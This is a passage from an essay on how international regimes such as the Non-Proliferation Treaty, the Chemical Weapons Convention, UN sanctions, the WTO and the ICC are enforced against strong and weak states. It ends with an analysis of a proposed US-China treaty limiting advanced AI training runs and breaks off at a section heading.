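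In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Six never had to appear because they had not accepted the court's authority over such cases. The court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

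### India's refusal

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the treaty discriminated between states with the bomb and states without it. It tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming a group to coordinate their export controls. India tested openly in 1998, and several countries imposed sanctions, which the United States largely lifted within a few years. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from their rules at American request, allowing it to buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

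*Who watches the watchers* (2026), an essay on monitoring AI, concludes that India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty "worked". It did, though India endured more than thirty years of restricted nuclear trade, which few countries could have done. India also became too useful to isolate, since Washington wanted a large partner in Asia. The treaty did not dominate India as Soviet troops dominated Hungary, because India could stay out, and it never promised to comply. Its success makes compliance less attractive to countries that did promise.

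### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but violated it in the 1980s, when its scientists worked on uranium enrichment at its main nuclear site while inspectors regularly checked declared material in other buildings there. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Security Council condemned the raid but imposed no penalty, and Iraq moved to a larger and more secret programme.

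Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War made real enforcement possible. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, and inspectors with unusually wide powers found and dismantled its nuclear programme over several years. Other states learned from the failure to detect the programme earlier, and from 1997 the IAEA offered countries an additional agreement that allowed inspectors to look for undeclared work. Coercion did contain a determined violator, but it took a war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

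In 2003 the non-proliferation regime could not protect a state that had ended its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council the following March that they had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks, without the Council's authorization. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so suspicion was reasonable, but it had nowhere to appeal if the strongest enforcer reached the wrong conclusion.

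Libya, another member that had cheated, agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme and ship the equipment abroad. Sanctions, secret talks with Britain and America, the interception of a cargo of centrifuge parts and perhaps the example of Iraq all contributed. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, got trade and diplomatic recognition in return. In 2011 NATO aircraft, under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, helped rebels to overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government soon cited Libya as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons, although NATO was not punishing Gaddafi for having pursued them.

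North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. North Korea announced that it was leaving, then stayed in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors. That deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea left for good. The Council did nothing about the withdrawal and imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test, in 2006.

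North Korea is still the only state to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had two protections that Iraq lacked. Its artillery could shell Seoul, which made attacking it extremely dangerous even before it had a bomb, and China did not want the North Korean government to fall. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor but decided to negotiate. These protections allowed a fairly weak state to resist the strongest country in the world, much as Hart would have expected.

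Fear of attack can undermine a rule in the same way as extortion did in the earlier model. If the weak state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the enforcer will inflict the full loss of 45 even if it complies, breaking the rule raises its expected loss by only 9, which is less than the 10 it gains by cheating, so it cheats. If the forbidden weapon would also deter the attack, the weak state has a much stronger reason to cheat.

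Most governments face far better odds. South Africa became less isolated after giving up its bombs, and nobody has invaded Brazil or Argentina since they abandoned their programmes. The problem arises for governments that the enforcer already regards as enemies, which are often the ones it most wants to restrain. Ukraine's experience is a different kind of warning, because Russia was one of the states that gave it assurances when it handed over its Soviet warheads, and Russia later invaded it.

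### Iran after the attacks

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iran had no nuclear weapons but was not fully complying with its nuclear obligations. It had enriched uranium far beyond the limits of the abandoned 2015 deal and held about 440 kg of near-weapons-grade material, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel began bombing the next day, and American aircraft later struck three nuclear sites. The IAEA's head said his inspectors had no proof of an organized effort to build a weapon. The Security Council had not authorized the attacks. The United States had nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly did too.

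Some defenders of the attacks regard them as the enforcement that the Council was unable to provide. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended most of the verification on which any later judgement would depend. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the IAEA has been unable to establish what happened to the near-weapons-grade uranium.

Another war began in 2026. In September an adviser to Iran's supreme leader said that Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until the American president and the Israeli prime minister had lost power, according to Iran International's *Iran will keep Hormuz closed until Trump falls from power* (2026). American military action was continuing in October, when Inkstick published *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). By blocking a route that much of the world's oil trade depends on, Iran showed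 that a weaker state can do serious harm to stronger ones, though much of the harm fell on countries that had not attacked it.

Inspections had still not resumed in November. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA told its members that Iran refused to discuss resuming them while under threat of American attack. The inspectors' only recent visit, from 12 to 15 September, was to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Iran said it was firmly committed to meeting its obligations again once conditions allowed. It also worried that others would misuse what inspectors learned, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Stalin had a similar fear in 1946, and in Iran's case foreign aircraft had already bombed sites that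 inspectors used to visit.

Iranian politicians are also considering whether to leave the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board. In the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, Melnikova (2026) argued that an early exit was unlikely and noted that neither Russia nor China supported it. By November, Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) counted the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, among those who wanted to reconsider membership. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its reports may be partly a bargaining tactic. As of mid-November Iran had not withdrawn, and it would have to give three months' notice.

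Iran has a legal right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other states would probably take withdrawal as proof that it wanted a bomb, and more attacks might follow. Staying has not kept it safe either, so neither membership nor exit offers a state in that position much protection from domination. The danger for everyone else is that the attacks, while destroying centrifuges, will have left Iran with a government more determined to replace them in secret.

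### What 128 agreements have in common

The NPT could be an unusually unequal treaty or a typical one. For *Who watches the watchers*, Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database on three dimensions:

- access, the authority to see and inspect;
- recourse, the ability to challenge a finding;
- burden, the weight of reporting and other duties.

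Access and burden rose almost together from one agreement to the next, but recourse lagged behind both, so agreements with stronger monitoring did not give the monitored states a matching power to respond. The essay also describes a trade-off between bilateral agreements, which had more inspection and heavier duties, and multilateral ones, which had more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect. Strong inspection of any kind is uncommon. In another analysis of the same 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40 per cent of the regulated weapons had no oversight.

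The finding about recourse is important, but the link between access and burden is less surprising than it looks, because one party's right to inspect is another party's duty to admit inspectors. The two would rise together even in a perfectly fair treaty. A lack of formal recourse also means different things in different treaties. When the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile plants, neither needed a tribunal, because either could retaliate by shutting out the other's inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that in agreements between two parties, 58 of 61 verification mechanisms had the parties inspecting each other. A small state inspected by a distant agency has no comparable way to retaliate.

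The coding records whether an agreement contains a mechanism, not whom it affects. The essay points out that the NPT looks almost mild by this measure because its inequality comes from the exemption of five states. The essay therefore also asks whether a regime's authority rests on consent and whether a state can leave without losing everything, which the data cannot show. The team did the work in a few days at a hackathon, so other researchers should repeat the coding before anyone relies heavily on the exact pattern.

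Brazil and Argentina have a more equal arrangement within the non-proliferation regime. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and since 1991 a joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants, alongside the IAEA. The two are close enough in power that either could threaten the other by leaving the arrangement.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is meant to treat nearly two hundred states as equals. It exempts no class of states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects great powers under the same rules as everyone else.

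| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the weapon | Five states | Nobody |
| Who must accept inspections | States without nuclear weapons | Every member |
| Duty of states that had the weapon | Negotiate in good faith | Declare it and destroy it by a deadline |
| Who can demand a special inspection | The IAEA | Any member |
| Who can impose the most serious penalties | The Security Council | The Security Council |

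An OPCW member that suspects another can ask for a challenge inspection at about twelve hours' notice. The Executive Council has 41 members, none of whom has a veto, and it can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. On paper, a small country could send inspectors into an American or Russian laboratory, and the host alone could not block them.

The convention has also disarmed great powers. The United States and Russia owned more than 90 per cent of the chemical weapons that members declared. Under OPCW monitoring, Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017 and the United States did so in 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, and nobody punished them. Even so, the convention has achieved much more disarmament than Article VI of the NPT.

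The formal equality of members under the Chemical Weapons Convention has been weaker when a great power objected. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's head, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although governments accused one another of violations many times.

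Punishment under the Chemical Weapons Convention is no more equal than under the NPT. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, gave up most of its declared stock and then used chemical weapons again. OPCW members suspended its voting rights in 2021, but Wasil recounts that Russia prevented stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had by then lost an election for its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, and it faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the alleged violations when Wasil wrote.

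Strong states probably accepted equal rules for chemical weapons mainly because they no longer needed the weapons much. Gas is unreliable on a battlefield, troops can protect themselves against it, and the countries with the largest stocks also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Hart expected powerful protectors to accept rules on matters they did not care to fight over, and the convention fits that expectation well. It shows that great powers will sometimes destroy a whole class of weapons under international inspection, but it is much weaker evidence that they would destroy a weapon on which they thought their survival depended.

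## Security Council, trade and court enforcement against strong and weak states

The non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties leave the most serious punishments to the UN Security Council, which can be very effective against a weak government. In July 1994 it authorised force against the officers who had overthrown Haiti's elected president. The officers agreed to give up power that September, when American paratroopers were already in the air. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to condemn the attack and demand a withdrawal, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

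### The veto and its price

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council more legal power over states than any other world body has. Once the Council finds a threat to peace or an act of aggression, it can order every UN member to cut trade, transport and diplomatic links with a country. If it thinks these measures are inadequate, it can use force. These decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them by voting against them. A Council member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a settlement, but it may vote on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

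Smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Tom Connally, an American senator, told their delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a draft in front of them. The smaller countries gave way because the alternative was a world body without the great powers or no world body at all.

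Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN and prevents the organization from going to war with them. The United States never joined the League of Nations, Germany and Japan left in 1933, and Italy left in 1937. No permanent member has left the UN. Without the veto, a majority could have ordered force against the Soviet Union when it invaded Hungary in 1956, and UN members would then have had to fight a nuclear power or ignore the order. Inis Claude, a scholar of collective security, thought the UN's founders had knowingly exempted the great powers from collective enforcement for this reason.

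The Korean War gives some support to the argument that the veto prevents wars between great powers. When North Korea attacked South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and so did not veto its call for military help for the South. By the end of the year, American soldiers under a UN flag were fighting Chinese soldiers. It is much harder to show that the veto has prevented other wars between great powers, because nuclear weapons would also explain why they have avoided fighting each other.

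In exchange, the great powers are exempt from Council enforcement. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member, and permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies, as the United States has done for Israel and Russia for Syria. Using the veto does some political damage to the state that casts it. Britain and France have not cast one since 1989, and since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member does.

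A veto also does not protect a permanent member from coercion by a stronger ally. Britain and France vetoed a resolution against their intervention at Suez in 1956, but the United States refused to support the pound while the fighting continued. Britain had a nuclear bomb, but it needed American money, so it stopped fighting the day after its first paratroopers landed.

### The army the Council never got

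The Charter's Article 43 was supposed to give the Council troops it could call on. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of the early negotiations, explains why it never did. In February 1946 the Council asked the military chiefs of the five permanent members to work out the details. They reported in April 1947 and agreed on much, including that the five should supply most of the force at first.

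The five permanent members could not agree on what forces each should contribute. Four of them wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mostly ships and another mostly soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute forces of the same size and make-up, unless the Council allowed an exception. If the weakest of the five could spare only 100 aircraft and no aircraft carriers, the Soviet rule would have limited them to 500 aircraft in total and no carriers. Under the other rule, the United States could have supplied most of the planes and ships, and the Council would have depended on the United States for any action far from land. The Soviet Union also wanted all troops back in their own countries within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task, while the other four would have let them return to agreed bases, possibly abroad.

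Estimates of the total also differed widely. In June 1947 the Americans suggested 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, and the Soviets 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. The Council failed to agree on the shares and stopped discussing the report in mid-July. The military chiefs' committee had given up by about August 1948, although it still meets every two weeks.

Because of the veto, the Council could not have sent this force against any of the five permanent members without that member's consent, so they were arguing about who would control an army for use against other states. Soviet suspicion of an American fleet under a UN flag was reasonable. But a fairer formula might not have saved the plan, because the Cold War was beginning and the five also disagreed about bases and command.

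The Security Council has no army, so it has to authorise volunteers, and strong states volunteer where they have something at stake. Weak states can therefore suffer from an enforcer's indifference as well as from its abuse of power. The United States offered to act in Haiti in 1994, when Haitian refugees were arriving by boat in Florida. In the same year, the Council cut its small peacekeeping force in Rwanda at the start of a genocide. It later approved 5,500 troops, but governments took months to provide them, and by then the killers had murdered at least half a million people.

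### How often sanctions succeed and whom they hurt

Economic sanctions are much more common than force. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues studied 204 episodes going back to the First World War. They scored each from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a full concession (4) to which sanctions contributed a little (2) counted as a failure. By this definition, 34 per cent of episodes succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and 21 per cent when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

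The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this figure was far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace war, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they help. Pape's question is more relevant if nobody can safely fight the violator.

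The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, studied 63 episodes of UN sanctions since 1991 that were aimed at particular people, companies or goods, and judged whether each achieved its purpose. Sanctions meant to make a target change its behaviour worked in 10 per cent of episodes. Those meant to constrain it, by making a forbidden activity harder or more expensive, worked in 28 per cent, and those meant to signal disapproval worked in 27 per cent. Constraint may be enough to enforce a ban on building something dangerous, because a government that cannot get the parts does not have to be persuaded to stop.

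A larger collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, began in 2020 with 729 cases and has since grown to well over a thousand. Success is judged mainly from official statements, and the success rate rose until the mid-1990s and then fell. Governments often say their policies have worked, so the trend is probably more reliable than the rate itself.

As with non-proliferation, these figures probably understate the effect of sanctions because they leave out threats that worked, a gap Daniel Drezner examined in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). But most of the evidence is about strong states punishing weak ones. In most of the cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the sender's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's, so the success rate of one in three mostly reflects senders with a very large advantage. Russia has been a much harder target. After it invaded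 Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves, but China and India bought its oil, Russia's economy was growing again within a year, and it continued the war.

Sanctions often hurt people who had no say in the violation. In *The Lancet Global Health*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (plausible range 368,000 to 761,000), about half of them among children under five. Sanctioned countries tend to have other troubles, such as wars and bad governments, and no statistical method can fully separate their effects from those of sanctions. Even a much lower death toll would be terrible for a policy that usually fails.

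The *Lancet* study found no clear effect of UN sanctions on mortality, possibly because the Council has mostly chosen narrower measures since the 1990s or because its members restrain one another. However, an earlier study by Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier (2015) found that UN sanctions reduced economic growth more than American ones did. Collective sanctions may therefore do less harm than unilateral ones, but the evidence is mixed.

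### Nicaragua's victory over the United States

In 1984 Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's authority over such disputes since 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered Central America. The court decided it could hear the case anyway, and the United States stopped taking part.

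On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by attacking Nicaragua and supporting the Contra rebels, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras another $100 million, and the aid went ahead.

A country that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did, and in October 1986 eleven members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with no practical effect. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected a government that was friendlier to Washington and badly needed American aid, and the next year that government dropped the claim for compensation.

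The court ruled for Nicaragua and most of the Council supported it, but Nicaragua had no way to make the United States lose much by disobeying. The court could not raise L in the compliance condition by declaring a breach.

### Permission to retaliate at the World Trade Organization

A country that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot veto the ruling, which stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser then refuses to change its policy, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods or suspend other commitments, up to the value of the trade it is losing. The WTO imposes no punishment itself, so the pressure to comply depends on how much the winner's retaliation would hurt the loser.

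| Winner | Loser and issue | Retaliation allowed per year | What the winner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999 | European Union, banana imports | $191 million | Put 100 per cent duties on selected European goods |
| Ecuador, 2000 | European Union, banana imports | $202 million | Never used the permission |
| Antigua and Barbuda, 2007 | United States, online gambling | $21 million | Never used the permission |

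The two banana cases are unusually easy to compare because the violator and the violation were the same and the permitted sums were almost equal. The United States put tariffs on European goods such as handbags within weeks. Ecuador imported mostly machinery and materials that its own firms needed, so taxing them would have hurt Ecuador more than Europe. The arbitrators also let Ecuador suspend European copyrights and other intellectual property rights, but doing so was complicated and likely to anger a large customer. The permission still had some value as a bargaining threat. The EU reached agreements with both countries in April 2001, although the wider banana dispute lasted until 2009.

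Antigua, an island state with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry that American law shut out of the US market. It won its WTO case against the United States in 2005 and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, about 46 seconds of American economic output. In 2013 Antigua received formal authorisation to suspend American copyrights up to that value, but it never did. The United States meanwhile withdrew its commitment to open its gambling market and compensated larger trading partners, including the EU.

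Small countries sometimes win trade disputes against large ones. In 1997 Costa Rica successfully challenged American limits on its cotton underwear, and the United States let them expire, though few Americans cared much about the issue. In a study of trade disputes from before and after the WTO's founding, the economist Chad Bown (2004) found that losing governments opened their markets further when the winner bought a large share of their exports.

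### France, Germany and the deficit rules

European Union members share much stronger institutions than other states do, but they too had trouble punishing the strongest among them. Countries that use the euro promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, under rules that Germany had insisted on and that allowed fines for persistent offenders. Portugal was the first to exceed the limit, in 2001, and it raised taxes and cut spending once the EU began proceedings against it. Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002 and again in 2003.

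In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked finance ministers to take the last step before possible fines against France and Germany over their budget deficits. Neither country could vote on its own case, which left 60 weighted votes among the euro members. The proposal needed 40, so 21 could block it. France and Germany could each cast 10 votes for the other, and Italy, which had a deficit problem of its own, had another 10, so they needed only one more country to block either proposal. The ministers suspended both procedures, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

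This resembles the earlier model of two large states that agree to exempt each other. Each gained more from its own freedom to borrow than it lost from the other's. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's highest court annulled the suspension but said it could not make the ministers adopt the next step. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

Later reforms made it harder for ministers to block a fine but did not end the favouritism. When asked in 2016 why France had received so much leeway, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, answered, "because it is France".

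In 2005, however, the EU's court fined France €20 million for letting fishermen sell undersized fish, plus nearly €58 million for every further six months it failed to comply. France paid. The court set the fine, so there was no vote for Germany to influence, and ignoring the ruling would have put at risk a legal system that French companies depend on. The amount was also small for France, and the dispute did not threaten the survival of its government.

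### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A powerful state can also punish the enforcer. The International Criminal Court (ICC), founded in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member states, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. The court can try members' citizens for crimes committed anywhere. It can also try people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory, and these could include American soldiers stationed there.

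The legal scholar Marc Weller sets out both sides of the legal dispute in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). States traditionally have to answer to an international tribunal only if they have consented, and the American government extends this rule to its citizens. The opposing argument is that any country may try a foreigner who commits such crimes on its soil, so a group of countries may give that power to a court they share. This argument is good for ordinary soldiers but weaker for serving presidents and prime ministers, whom other countries' courts traditionally cannot try.

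The United States began its current campaign against the International Criminal Court in 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. It first targeted individuals. In December 2025, for example, it sanctioned two appeals judges who had rejected an Israeli challenge, barring them from the country and freezing any American assets they had, as JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges* (2025) reported. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court, although only its members can dissolve it, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) noted.

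On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). American companies have six months to end their business with the court. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut it off from dollars, financial services and technology companies. They will also punish others who provide services to the court, which gives European banks and software firms a strong reason to avoid it. The United States, as the accused, is using the court's dependence on shared systems against it, much as a judge uses a billionaire's dependence on banks.

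In November, ICC judges closed the part of an Afghanistan investigation that could have led to charges against Americans. They cited the prosecutors' difficulty in securing evidence, and the prosecutors have appealed (ABC News, *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes*, 2026). That part had been dormant since 2021 (Reuters, *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations*, 2026), so the sanctions may have had nothing to do with the ruling, but a court under this much pressure will struggle to convince people of that.

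A week later the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, described in The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026), called the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and said the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court already had a warrant out for one of the three, Vladimir Putin. These governments cooperated openly, whereas the superpowers had partly hidden their cooperation over nuclear weapons. But none of the three had joined the court, so they were resisting a rule they had never accepted.

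The court's members have not given in so far. On 7 December 2026 they unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 countries to seek an end to the sanctions, which take effect on 7 April 2027. The group cannot take decisions for the members, and the meeting did not adopt American demands to limit the court's powers, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). However, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power over serving leaders of non-member states. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the sanctioned judges are suing the American government. A ruling under American law could therefore bring the quickest relief.

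By the end of 2025, everyone the court had convicted of atrocities came from Africa. Several of their governments had asked it to investigate, so this is not simply the result of outsiders targeting weaker countries. But no American, Russian or Chinese citizen has stood trial there.

### Two American steel tariffs

The United States obeyed a WTO ruling against its steel tariffs in 2003. President George W. Bush had imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel in March 2002, to last three years, and the EU and seven other WTO members complained. They won the final appeal in November 2003. The EU had listed $2.2 billion of American exports for retaliation, including Florida citrus fruit and textiles from the Carolinas, and a presidential election was a year away. Bush dropped the tariffs on 4 December, about 15 months early.

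Europe was strong enough to hurt the United States and chose its targets well, so mutual coercion appears to have worked in this case. However, WTO rules do not punish past violations, so the United States had 20 months of protection without penalty. Many Americans also wanted the tariffs removed. A study for companies that buy steel estimated that higher prices had eliminated about 200,000 jobs in 2002, more than the steel industry employed. Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose.

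In 2018 President Donald Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on steel. The EU was about as strong relative to the United States as before, and it retaliated within weeks. Steel users complained again, but this time the tariff stayed, although President Joe Biden later exempted a quota of European steel. When a WTO panel ruled against the United States in 2022, the US government rejected the ruling. It could also appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped functioning in December 2019 because American governments had spent years blocking the appointment of new judges.

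### Power, domestic interests or reputation

In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, which may have oil. Nigerian troops held the peninsula, and most of its residents considered themselves Nigerian. Nigeria, which had several times Cameroon's population, protested the ruling but began to withdraw in 2006 and finished handing over the peninsula in 2008. The UN arranged the talks between the two countries, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed their agreement.

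| Violation | Could the challenger do serious harm? | Domestic opposition to the violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American support for the Contras | No | Substantial | Continued |
| American limits on online gambling | No | Little | Continued |
| American steel tariffs of 2002 | Yes | Strong | Ended within a month of the ruling |
| American steel tariffs of 2018 | Yes | Strong | Continued |
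| Nigerian control of Bakassi | No | Little | Ended after four to six years |

Comparable power was neither necessary nor sufficient for securing compliance, as Cameroon won without it and Europe lost in 2018 despite having it. Domestic opposition did not guarantee compliance either, since both steel tariffs had many opponents. Five hand-picked cases cannot settle much, but they count against any single-cause explanation.

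Reputation probably explains a good part of Nigeria's behaviour. Its president, Olusegun Obasanjo, wanted debt relief and a larger role in African diplomacy, and governments more powerful than his were watching. A superpower doesn't face that pressure from stronger states. If the United States had cared only about its reputation, it should have obeyed in the gambling case as it did over steel, because ignoring a tiny country looks at least as bad as ignoring a large one.

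Power and domestic interests may work together. Retaliation against Florida oranges gave orange growers a reason to oppose a steel tariff that otherwise hardly affected them. Europe, unlike Antigua, could create such opponents inside the United States. Those opponents still needed a president who cared about losing their votes and thought the rules were worth keeping. Bush apparently did both, while Trump was readier to accept a trade war. This is fairly encouraging for self-binding between states of nearly equal power, although one election can undo it.

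### Whether most compliance needs coercion

Looking only at disputes makes governments seem more lawless than they are. *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argue that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, with hardly any coercion. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, following an existing rule saves effort, and officials generally feel they ought to keep promises. In this account, breaches come mostly from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. Better reporting, technical help and patient argument do more good in such cases than sanctions, which are hard to organize and fall mainly on weak states.

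George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was largely because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need larger punishments. In the earlier model, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that could gain 1 by cheating obeys if it would otherwise lose about 0.1 per period. If it could gain 30, the loss has to be at least 3.3. We therefore can't learn how to enforce deep treaties from compliance with shallow ones, however many there are.

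Later research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that had formally promised not to restrict certain payments mostly kept the promise, even when it was inconvenient. Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined the evidence and concluded that much of the effect came from the kind of country that makes such a promise. Studies of non-proliferation have had the same difficulty, because some states that comply never wanted a bomb.

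The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is one of the best examples supporting Chayes and Chayes's argument, since it required whole industries to change and nearly every country complied. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, other governments helped pay to close its factories. But they also restricted its exports of the banned chemicals, and the treaty limited trade with countries that stayed out. This combination of help and pressure worked on a great power that was short of money and had no strong reason to keep the chemicals.

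Chayes and Chayes are convincing about ordinary treaties and about states that want to comply but cannot. Downs and colleagues are more convincing about rules that a government would gain a great deal by breaking. Their argument implies that the most demanding agreements need the strongest enforcement, which is an uncomfortable conclusion because great powers are hard to enforce against. The United States, for example, ignored the judgment Nicaragua won against it, with almost no consequences.

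## Proposed agreements to limit advanced AI and who would enforce them

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call a treaty to stop the development of advanced AI "deep", because governments would have to give up something they are spending enormous sums to get. By their argument, it would need unusually strong enforcement. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would put the United States and China in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published it in November 2025. The institute's researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft's fifteen articles make it fairly clear who could force whom to do what.

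### Control by two governments

The draft bans training runs, the computations that create AI models, if they use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

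A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need permission from the United States and China. But American and Chinese companies would also need permission from both governments. Between the two leading powers, this is much more mutual than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections.

The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. They would pay for the treaty's technical staff and appoint and dismiss its head, and each could veto its decisions. They could invite other members to join a debate or, eventually, the Council.

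The amendment rule is probably the most unequal part of the draft. A change to the treaty takes effect for every member once the Council agrees, and the Council can ignore suggestions from everybody else. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it. Under the draft, a small country that joined a narrow AI treaty could later be bound by a broad one, and could leave only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

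### Accusing a council member

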